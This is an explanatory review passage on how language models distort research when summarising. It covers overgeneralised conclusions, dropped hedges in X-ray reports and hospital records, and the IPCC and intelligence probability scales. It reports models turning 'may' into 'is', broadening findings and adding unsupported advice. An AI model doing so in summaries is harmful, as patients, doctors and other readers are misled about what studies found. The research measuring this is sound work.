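- A *generic generalisation* is in the present tense, has no quantifier such as "many" or "75%", and applies a result to a whole category. Their example is "parental warmth is protective".
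- A *present-tense generalisation* extends a result beyond the sample by describing it as current. In one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.
- An *action-guiding generalisation* recommends something. "Patients benefit from this therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend this therapy".

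They called a text "generalized" if its results included at least one such claim, and "restricted" if not. A summary counted as overgeneralized if it was generalized but its source was restricted. Two researchers labelled the texts, and a third, who didn't know where each text came from, checked 100 of them. Agreement was high, at 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The three kinds overlap, because generics are in the present tense by definition and recommendations usually are too. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results by kind for eight sets of summaries from older models. In all eight, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present. For those models at least, the main score in effect counted the summaries that introduced the present tense.

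### Results for ten models

The researchers collected 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, such as the *Lancet*, and 100 from journals that cover many sciences or review psychology, such as *Nature*. Ten models, released between 2023 and early 2025, wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts. Three of the models also wrote 600 summaries of 100 full medical articles.

Only the medical abstracts went to all ten models. The table shows the share of texts with at least one generalised conclusion. The plain prompt was just a request for a summary, the second included an instruction to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, and the third included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

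| Text | Plain prompt | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | | |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

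Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 contained broad claims more often than the original abstracts did, exceeding the abstracts' 20% by 26 to 73 percentage points. Peters and Chin-Yee describe these differences, the paper's best-known figures, as overgeneralising in 26–73% of cases. That percentage counts all 100 abstracts, including the 20 that already contained a broad claim. Of the other 80, Llama 3.3 broadened 71 with the plain prompt (89%), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 (18%). None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts.

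Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The Llama models did, rising from 51% to 89%. But with the plain prompt, DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 produced fewer generalised summaries than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

The results also depend heavily on the kind of journal. Subtracting the medical abstracts from the totals leaves 100 abstracts from other journals, 88 of which already contained a generalised conclusion. With the plain prompt, the four older models each produced between 83 and 91 generalised summaries of those 100. Nearly all of their net broadening therefore happened in medicine, where top journals often prefer the past tense. The newer models summarised only medical abstracts, so their high rates may not apply to other fields.

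Those 88 abstracts also show how often human authors make broad claims. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that AI researchers do the same in 52.5% of abstracts of AI evaluation papers, turning a finding about particular models into a claim about AI in general.

#### Temperature and the request for accuracy

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion by 76%. If half of a model's summaries contained one at 0.7, about 19% would at 0. Most people can't make this change, because many chatbot websites don't offer the setting.

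Asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a generalised conclusion by 1.90 compared with the plain prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Asking for step-by-step work made no significant difference overall.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt may have worked like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that the prompt didn't define "inaccurate," so a model could treat "the drug works" as an accurate gist of a successful trial. Other studies of prompting have had mixed results, so this one doesn't show that asking a model to be careful will always backfire.

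### What "nearly five times more likely" means

Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries of the 100 full articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise research for doctors. These expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 6.72 times as high in the models' summaries as in the articles, and 4.85 times as high as in the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

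The 4.85 is an *odds ratio*, but the paper says the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain a generalised conclusion, which readers will naturally take as a ratio of probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance it happens divided by the chance it doesn't, so a 40% chance has odds of 40 to 60. If 40% of the expert summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, multiplying those odds by 4.85 would give the models a share of about 76%, which is less than twice as high.

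The difference between odds and probability is clearest with Llama 3.3. Its summaries of abstracts had about 39 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion that the originals had. The paper also describes this ratio as how many times more likely the summaries were to generalise. But 20% of the medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion, and 39 times that share would be 780%. With the plain prompt, 89% of the summaries had one, which is about four and a half times the share in the originals.

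The odds ratio of 4.85 also averages over very different models. Compared with the expert summaries, GPT-4 Turbo at a temperature of 0.7 had about twice the odds of making a broad generalization, while DeepSeek had about 29 times the odds. Half of the 600 summaries came from running ChatGPT-4 on the same articles three times.

Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* kept the number but applied it to a larger set of models and summaries. It reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The comparison with experts included no Llama model and covered only the 600 article summaries.

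### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have fully repeated the study on newer models. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, the blogger Grawitch used the three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise Peters and Chin-Yee's own article. The same generalisations did not reliably appear, but Grawitch calls the test anecdotal, and one article is too few to estimate a rate.

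The clinical trial summaries that Williams collected from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are less encouraging. Williams instructed the models to use only the trial record and set the temperature to 0. Even so, the lowest of the six average scores was for unsupported claims (those that go beyond the trial data), at 1.55 out of 3, where 1 is a clear violation. This category includes invention as well as overgeneralisation, and the hand-scored sample was small, but the result suggests that a low temperature and a strict prompt are not enough to keep summaries within the trial data.

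A third study found that models rarely widened the population. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had fourteen models answer 222 questions from four medical guidelines and support each claim with a quotation. An LLM judge then looked for "scope inflation", such as applying advice for people with diabetes to all patients. The judge found it in 0.7% to 3.6% of the claims that had an exact quotation, depending on the model.

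These rates are far lower than Peters and Chin-Yee's, but the two studies count different things. Guidelines already give general advice, so a model has less room to broaden them. Zhang and colleagues also counted changes of population, not tense. Because they put each faulty claim in only one category, they may have counted some widened claims among the much more common "unsupported additions".

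Singha Roy and colleagues tested research reports, which combine many sources. Depending on the set of questions, 25–27% of claims from GPT-5.6 Sol had a smoothing score of 3 or more, compared with 45–54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% from Gemini Deep Research. Claude's advantage over GPT models in the 2025 study therefore doesn't carry over to this task. Recent models clearly still make overly broad claims, but how often they do so in ordinary summaries of a single paper is still unknown.

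### How people and models read generics

How much harm a generic does depends on how readers interpret it. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 192 laypeople and 240 experts rated 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. The laypeople had no postgraduate degree, and most of the experts were psychologists or biomedical researchers. Each conclusion appeared as a generic (such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, or hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that".

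Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and how credible it was, both on five-point scales. The researchers also collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Across all groups, past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied, and hedged ones scored 0.30 points lower. The past-tense versions were also rated slightly more credible than the generics, so writers can be cautious about scope without losing credibility.

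The next table shows how each group's ratings of generics differed from laypeople's.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist who writes "statins reduce heart attacks" may therefore mean something narrower than the public will understand. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, which suggests that knowledge of the subject matters more than an advanced degree.

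Laypeople also paid less attention to tense than psychologists did. When a generic became a past-tense statement, psychologists' ratings of how widely it applied fell 0.49 points more than laypeople's. Laypeople still took past-tense conclusions to apply quite broadly, so a summary that keeps the past tense may not stop them from overgeneralising. The change of tense behind many of the overgeneralisations in the 2025 study may therefore alter a specialist's reading more than a layperson's.

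The researchers then asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect of a treatment. Among people who made a choice, 64% preferred "This study suggests that" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its responses, and DeepSeek in 4%. A stated preference doesn't show how a model will write, but ChatGPT-5's preference is consistent with the habit Peters and Chin-Yee found in earlier versions of ChatGPT.

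These ratings have two important limits. Participants saw each sentence without the surrounding article, and they may have been judging how broad it sounded rather than whether the finding would hold for everyone.

### When a broader conclusion is an error

Grawitch argues that Peters and Chin-Yee's score counts too much as a mistake. Readers want a summary to explain what a study means, which takes some interpretation. An abstract is one of the most cautious parts of a paper, while the discussion section is where researchers connect the results to other research and explain why they matter. A summary that goes beyond the abstract may go no further than the discussion section does. On this view, their study measured how closely summaries followed the original wording and can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

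The objection is stronger because generics are vague. If a reader takes "the drug works" to mean that it helps a fair number of patients, the summary hasn't misled that reader about the trial.

In one of the study's examples, an abstract reported that among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated with" a lower incidence of certain cancers and fewer cancer deaths than no surgery. DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated with" but kept the population and the comparison.

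In the other, a trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, improved blood sugar control more than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim of safety that was not in the quoted conclusion. Each summary counts as one overgeneralisation, though the second changed far more.

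Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generalising is sometimes justified and useful, and did not judge whether the broader claims were true. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary wants to know what the text claims. The original authors may have avoided a broader conclusion because they lacked the evidence for it. Peters told Live Science that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful, until you realize it's changed the meaning".

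Peters goes further in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, saying that many original articles had no "problematic generalisations" but their summaries did. The study did not assess which generalisations the evidence justified, so it doesn't support calling any of them problematic.

The full-article test is a better answer to Grawitch. The models had the whole paper and were compared with it rather than with its abstract, yet they still generalised much more often. The *Journal Watch* writers had to state the upshot for busy doctors, and they did so without generalising significantly more often than the articles. So a useful summary doesn't have to generalise. But those writers were experts writing for other experts, and Peters and Chin-Yee point out that a university press office might do worse. The Cardiff studies found that press releases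 often exaggerate.

The study still shows that several widely used models made broader claims than their sources, and did so more often than expert summarisers. The figures don't show how many of those claims were unjustified or misled anyone. A summary is clearly wrong to present a broader conclusion as the study's finding when the source never draws it, even in its discussion. The error is serious when the missing detail could change a decision. A doctor who read only Llama's sentence about dulaglutide would not know that the reported benefit covered 26 weeks, and might rely on that sentence to prescribe the drug for years.

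## From "may" to "is": hedges that disappear

When a summariser drops the word "may", "the drug may work" becomes "the drug works". The claim is still about the same drug and patients, but it now sounds certain. In 2026, two research teams measured how often language models make this kind of change, Belem and colleagues in scientific findings and X-ray reports, and Du and colleagues in hospital records. Both found that models often remove uncertainty, but their most striking figures cover narrower cases than a quick reading suggests.

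### One sentence from an X-ray report

Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase sentences from chest X-ray reports, and then paraphrase their own paraphrases. One radiologist wrote, "There could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning a little fluid may have collected around the lungs. In successive versions, "could be" became "may be present" and then "are present".

The first change is harmless because both phrases allow for a patient with no fluid, but the second change rules that patient out. Suppose radiologists write the original sentence about 100 patients, and 30 of them turn out to have fluid. "There could be effusions" is a fair description of all 100 scans, but "effusions are present" is false for 70 patients.

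According to Du and colleagues in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), radiologists use such hedges deliberately because other doctors need to know how uncertain a diagnosis is before they act on it. They point out that a possible diagnosis may call for another scan, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues define *certainty distortion* as a meaningful change in expressed certainty during a rewrite that should preserve meaning. The term covers both gains in certainty, or certainty inflation, and losses.

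To measure it, a judge reads the source and the rewrite side by side and decides which one presents the main finding more confidently. The judge can answer that either text is clearly or slightly more confident, or that there is no clear difference. These answers become scores from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to +2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain), which give three rates:

distortion = share of pairs that don't score 0

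inflation = share of pairs that score above 0

deflation = share of pairs that score below 0

The researchers compared texts directly because programs that score one text at a time miss small differences. One such program gave a certainty of 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" a conclusion, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it.

GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, judged each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour a text for its position. For the science sentences, its two answers conflicted in 7–18% of pairs, depending on the task and on which model wrote the rewrite. GPT-5.1 reviewed these conflicts and resolved about two-thirds of them.

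The researchers also asked 129 American adults with degrees to compare 20 pairs each. Their agreement was weak, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's answers matched individual people's about as well as those people's answers matched one another's, and they matched the average answer better than the older programs' did. The rates below therefore describe how confident a text sounds to people on average, and two readers could easily disagree about any one pair.

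The judge can also report changes that aren't there. In an early test, it correctly identified 99 of 100 sentences that the researchers had made less certain and 91 of 100 that they had made more certain. But among 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it found a change in 13, nine of them increases in certainty, and gave contradictory answers on another 25. Some of these may be real differences, since the researchers barely agreed on which of these pairs were equal. They later revised the judge's prompt and added GPT-5.1, so the final version may make fewer mistakes. Even so, false alarms could account for much of a distortion rate of 10% or 15%.

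### Results for single sentences

The main experiment used 397 scientific findings from the SPICED dataset and 800 sentences from X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences sounded certain and half uncertain. Five models paraphrased both the findings and the X-ray sentences. They also rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist might and put the X-ray sentences into simpler language.

Certainty changed in 37.5–75% of the science rewrites and 12.5–38.3% of the X-ray rewrites, depending on the model and task. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it roughly equally often on science, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on X-ray reports.

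In one typical case, a researcher wrote that the happiness from having a child "may be strongest" the first time, and Gemini's paraphrase said that it "is strongest". In another, scientists reported that their studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can help wounds regenerate after amputation. Claude, Gemini and Qwen all wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" this, which treats the claim as settled.

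A summary has little room to make an already certain sentence more certain or a very uncertain one less certain. To check whether this explained the imbalance, the researchers compared the quarter of science sentences that sounded least certain with the quarter that sounded most certain. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50–75% of the least certain sentences but lowered it in only 20–50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also raised certainty in about a fifth of the most certain sentences.

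#### Larger models

The researchers gave the two tasks with the most distortion to larger models from three of the companies. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that became more certain or less certain.

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | X-ray paraphrase: more certain | X-ray paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
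| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Larger Claude models inflated certainty less in the news sentences, but size made no consistent difference on the X-ray sentences. The two larger GPT models lowered certainty in the news sentences more often than they raised it, so inflation is common but not universal. GPT-5.4 mini judged its own rewrites here, which might have helped its score, but one of the older programs also gave it the lowest distortion rate on news.

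#### What "up to 75%" counts

Belem and colleagues report that certainty distortion affects "up to 75%" of outputs. This figure is for the worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the worst task, rewriting single sentences as news. It combines the 48.6% of sentences that became more certain with the 26.7% that became less certain.

The rate also includes slight changes in certainty. When the researchers counted only rewrites that were clearly more or less certain, the rate for news fell to 4.3–15.6%, depending on the model. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

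Human journalists change certainty too. The judge detected a change in 23.9% of the journalists' sentences that matched these findings, compared with 44.3–75.3% of the models' rewrites. The comparison is loose, because the journalists were writing whole stories and had other information. When the researchers scored the five models' news rewrites with one of the older programs, it detected a change in only 28.7–41.8% of them, so a rate from one measure is a poor benchmark for a rate from another.

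Some of the increase in certainty comes from shortening, since hedges take up words. But when the researchers looked only at rewrites within one word of the original length, several models still raised certainty in about 45–55% of the news sentences.

### Whole abstracts and whole reports

Most people give a model a whole document, so Belem and colleagues had the five original models paraphrase 500 academic abstracts and summarise each one in a sentence. The models also paraphrased and simplified the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched each claim or sentence with its counterpart, then compared their certainty. A claim with no counterpart didn't count as distorted.

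| Text | Share with changed certainty | Share that became more certain | Increases for each decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from abstracts | 15.0–24.8% | 11.3–22.7% | 3.1–11.3 |
| Sentences from X-ray reports | 2.0–5.0% | 1.4–3.3% | 0.9–4.6 |

These rates are far below 75%, but changes in abstracts leaned much more towards certainty than changes in single sentences did. A person who uses a model to review literature will see fewer altered claims than the headline suggests, but most of the altered claims will sound too certain.

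The rate for X-ray reports is low partly because most sentences in a full report are plain descriptions, such as "The right lung is clear", with no hedge to lose. By contrast, half of the single sentences came from a pool of uncertain ones. A rate per sentence also makes the problem look smaller than a rate per report would. The reports in the single-sentence experiment averaged about six sentences. If 2–5% of sentences change independently, about 11–26% of six-sentence reports will contain at least one changed sentence. The share would be lower if the changes cluster in a few reports.

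The researchers treat these results as initial evidence, because they didn't check the document judge against independent human ratings. They tested it on 160 pairs of X-ray sentences with known changes, but they also used those pairs to improve it.

### Five rounds of paraphrase

When models paraphrased their own output five times, most of the change in the scientific findings came in the first round, but the X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain. Compared with the original, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40% after five. The share of X-ray sentences that had become less certain stayed below 15% for four of the five models.

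X-ray reports may have more hedges to lose in later rounds than scientific findings do. The researchers counted 4.84 hedging words per 100 words in their X-ray sentences and 1.54 in the scientific findings. In the two models whose histories they plotted, an X-ray sentence that had become more certain than its source rarely returned to the source's level of certainty.

### Telling the model to preserve certainty

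Belem and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts for the science sentences. They first told the models to preserve the meaning, then also told them not to hallucinate, and finally added, "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text."

Averaged across the models, all three instructions together reduced distortion from 64.3% to 41.9% for news and from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases. Only the instruction about certainty corrected the tendency to overstate certainty. With all three, 19.4% of paraphrases became more certain, down from 26.7%, and 20.7% became less certain, down from 23.9%. Because errors in the two directions were then about equally common, an editor who looked only at the average change in certainty would miss the two in five paraphrases that were still distorted.

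Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) report in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to fix the grammar.

Lowering the temperature to 0 increased distortion by 9–20% across the models, mostly by adding certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the same setting sharply reduced overgeneralisation, so a user who chooses it to preserve a claim's scope could lose some of its hedges.

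### Hedges in hospital records

Du and colleagues followed individual diagnoses instead of comparing whole sentences. They collected 1,200 documents from two public datasets, 200 of each of six types, including discharge diagnoses, radiology findings and pathology reports. A program searched the documents for cue phrases and linked each cue to its target, the condition or finding it modified. This produced 9,184 pairs at five levels of certainty.

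| Level | Examples of cues | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of", "denies" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "may be", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
| Not asserted | "rule out", "?" | 706 |

The last level covers conditions that a doctor only plans to check, as in "rule out pneumonia".

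Three models wrote a short handoff summary of each document for another clinician, and a plain-language version for the patient. A *guarded* prompt added several rules, including "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements." The researchers calculated three main rates:

target retained = targets that appear in the output / all targets in the source

level retained = retained targets with the same level of certainty / retained targets

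certainty assertion = retained targets that have lost their cue and become flat statements / retained targets

Suppose a doctor's note has ten targets and the summary mentions five, so the target rate is 50%. Of those five, two keep their level of certainty, two become flat statements, and one shifts slightly. The share that keep their level and the share that become flat statements are therefore both 40%.

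The next table shows the results with the plain prompt and then, after the arrow, with the guarded one.

| Model and reader | Target retained | Level retained | Certainty assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, clinician | 55% → 68% | 43% → 63% | 42% → 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, clinician | 50% → 62% | 46% → 63% | 38% → 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b, clinician | 53% → 59% | 44% → 56% | 38% → 29% |
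| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient | 33% → 37% | 34% → 43% | 45% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient | 47% → 48% | 39% → 46% | 43% → 37% |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient | 48% → 51% | 38% → 48% | 43% → 34% |

With the plain prompt, models kept the original level of certainty for 34–46% of the targets they retained and turned about two in five into flat statements. The guarded prompt raised the share kept at the original level in every case, but to 62.5% at most. The versions for patients were less accurate than those for clinicians, and patients are less able to spot a missing "possible".

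The two-in-five figure covers only the targets that the summaries retained. With the plain prompt, the models left out roughly half to two-thirds of the targets, so 15–23% of all targets in the source became flat statements. Leaving out a diagnosis can also harm a patient, but it doesn't create false certainty.

Du and colleagues found that models rarely shifted towards doubt, adding uncertainty to only about 1–2% of retained targets. Belem and colleagues found a much larger shift towards doubt. The two methods probably detect different changes, since a rewrite can sound less confident overall without changing the cue attached to a diagnosis.

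#### Models could often classify the cues

Du and colleagues then tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could interpret the cues. They gave it definitions of the levels and 500 short snippets, 100 from each level. It classified 78.4% correctly, compared with an average of 20% for guessing. It did best on conditions that were certainly absent and worst on possible ones. When ranking snippets by certainty, it got the whole order right 86% of the time with two snippets and 48% with five.

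When the same model rewrote documents with the plain prompt, it had kept the level of only 39–46% of retained targets. Du and colleagues conclude that models give hedges too little priority when they shorten or simplify, and that recognising them is not the main difficulty. This is plausible, but the classification test was also easier. The model had one marked target, a short passage and a list of definitions, while the documents in the rewriting tasks averaged 572 words.

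#### Problems with the clinical figures

More than a third of the pairs, 3,233 of 9,184, are plain negations such as "no pneumonia", not hedges. Du and colleagues don't report rewriting results for each level, so the rate for real hedges could be quite different from the average. For example, if 35% of retained pairs are negations and models keep 45% of all levels, then keeping 80% of the negations would mean keeping only 26% of the hedges, while keeping 30% of the negations would mean keeping 53% of the hedges.

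Two of the researchers checked 891 of the 9,184 pairs and found that the program had extracted 82% correctly. If that rate holds throughout, about 1,650 pairs have the wrong cue or target.

Some cues don't have a single level. The paper's full list of cues puts "possible" and "could be" under both "possibly present" and "not asserted". "Concerning for" marks a condition as probable in the main table but as possible in the full list. A model that rewrote "concerning for pneumonia" as "probable pneumonia" would keep the level according to the table but raise it according to the list.

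A larger problem is that Du and colleagues don't explain how they identified the level of certainty in a model's output. If they searched for the same cue phrases, they would have missed hedges that were worded differently. "You may have pneumonia" would count as a flat statement, because "may have" is not on the full list. This would affect the patient versions most, since the models had to replace medical phrases with everyday ones. Kwon ran into this problem with an automatic scorer for AI memory notes, which recorded a lost hedge when a model reworded "(unconfirmed)" as "pending confirmation".

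The reported outcomes also leave 7–16% of retained targets unaccounted for, depending on the model and prompt. Each target should have kept its level, become a flat statement, moved part of the way towards certainty or become less certain, but these four rates add up to only 84–93%.

Other research gives more reason to be careful with cue lists. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) found only a moderate correlation, 0.55, between the number of hedges in a sentence and how certain people judged it to be. The sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" expresses uncertainty but contains no word from the usual lists.

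The choice of which hedges to count can reverse a result. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with summaries of them. Relative to their length, the summaries had fewer hedges overall and fewer conversational hedges, but formal hedges were more common. A researcher who counted only formal hedges would have concluded that summarising made the text more cautious.

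These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, and the undetected rewordings would make the models look worse than they are. They don't account for the effect of the guarded prompt, since the researchers scored both sets of outputs the same way. Belem and colleagues, who used no cue list, also found that models tend to add certainty to medical text, though at much lower rates. The three models in the clinical study were small or mid-sized and date from 2025, so stronger models may keep more hedges.

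### Changing the report to see if the summary follows

A third team inserted hedges themselves instead of searching for existing ones. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) replaced terms in 300 radiology reports and checked whether six models' summaries changed to match. In one report, they changed "no evidence of" an inflamed gallbladder to "cannot exclude" it. The new summary correctly told the patient that inflammation "cannot be ruled out".

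GPT-5 mini did best, preserving the level of certainty in about 85% of its summaries of the altered reports, according to a GPT-5 judge. But its summaries failed to reflect 22.3% of the changes to certainty terms, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's failed to reflect 19.6%. The two models missed 8.1% and 11.7% of changes to disease names, respectively, which suggests that they follow the diagnosis more closely than the words expressing how certain it is.

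These rates are much better than those from the hospital records, but the models were different and the judge could accept a reworded hedge. The texts were also only the *impression* sections of reports, where radiologists state their main conclusions. Some of the misses may not be summarisation errors, because Paschali and colleagues counted a change as missed whenever the judge didn't list it as a difference. The planted terms could also contradict the rest of a report, and a model that removed the contradiction would score lower.

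Two radiologists rated 105 of GPT-5 mini's summaries and agreed only moderately on whether each one preserved the source's level of certainty (0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5's ratings agreed with each radiologist's about as well as the radiologists' ratings agreed with each other.

Models sometimes added words about confidence that the radiologist had not used. The researchers classified 100 unsupported additions in 66 of these summaries, and 12 were of this kind. The most common kind, with 45 cases, was follow-up advice that was not in the report.

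## Probability words, official scales and levels of confidence

A summary can keep every hedge and still change how likely a claim sounds, because the same word means different things in different documents. In everyday speech, "likely" has no fixed meaning. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, it means a probability of at least 66%. In US intelligence reports, it means 55–80%. If a summariser copies the word without the definition, readers have to supply their own definition.

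### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had worked on the report. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recounts that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent put them at 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, whose answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, even though they had agreed on the wording.

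Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that set "almost certain" at about 93%, "probable" at 75%, "chances about even" at 50%, "probably not" at 30% and "almost certainly not" at 7%. They wanted analysts to save "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to stop writing "serious possibility". Some colleagues objected that such definitions gave language "a bogus precision", and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion survey, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

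### Two official scales

Official vocabularies came later. The table compares the IPCC's scale with the one from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The IPCC's scale appears in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), and ODNI's in *Analytic Standards* (2015), which analysts usually call ICD 203.

| IPCC term | IPCC range | ICD 203 term | ICD 203 range |
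|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an American intelligence report but only "about as likely as not" in an IPCC climate report. The American ranges don't overlap, but the IPCC's do, so anything "very likely" on the IPCC scale is also "likely", which strictly speaking sets only a minimum probability. A briefing that draws on both kinds of report could therefore use "likely" for a 56% chance in one paragraph and a 90% chance in the next, and still be faithful to both sources.

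Definitions are also easy to lose. Schneider and colleagues note that a 2022 IPCC report gives its ranges in a footnote, the sort of text that summarisers leave out.

### Likelihood and confidence

Both organisations separate *likelihood*, which is how probable they judge an event to be, from *confidence*, which is how good they think the evidence for that judgement is. The IPCC has five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to treat confidence as a probability.

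Suppose hydrologists write, "It is likely that the river will flood the lower town by 2050 (low confidence)", and a summary leaves out "(low confidence)". The summary keeps the event, the date and the likelihood, but the reader can no longer tell how easily new evidence could change the forecast.

A simplified calculation shows how much that can matter. Suppose the panel's evidence is a set of equally good computer simulations, 70% of which produce a flood. Another team then runs 20 more, and only 6 of those do.

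| Original evidence | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 floods in 10 simulations | 70% | 13 in 30, or 43% |
| 700 floods in 1,000 simulations | 70% | 706 in 1,020, or 69% |

A town council that knew it was in the first situation might pay for more research before building a flood wall, but in the second, more simulations of this kind would waste money. The council can't tell from the shortened summary which situation it is in.

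Omitting the confidence level is worse for readers who know the IPCC's rules. Under the guidance, authors can leave it out when it is "high" or "very high", so a likelihood with no rating implies strong evidence. If a summary deletes "low confidence", those readers would infer the opposite of what the panel wrote. Likelihoods with low confidence should be uncommon, because a stated likelihood is expected to have high confidence behind it and authors are supposed to explain any low-confidence finding they include.

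A summariser can also merge the two scales. If a panel calls a flood likely but has low confidence in that judgement, the summary "The panel has low confidence that the river will flood" makes a flood sound improbable.

ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to prevent this confusion. As a result, someone who summarizes a report by picking out its key sentence will include the likelihood but omit the confidence level.

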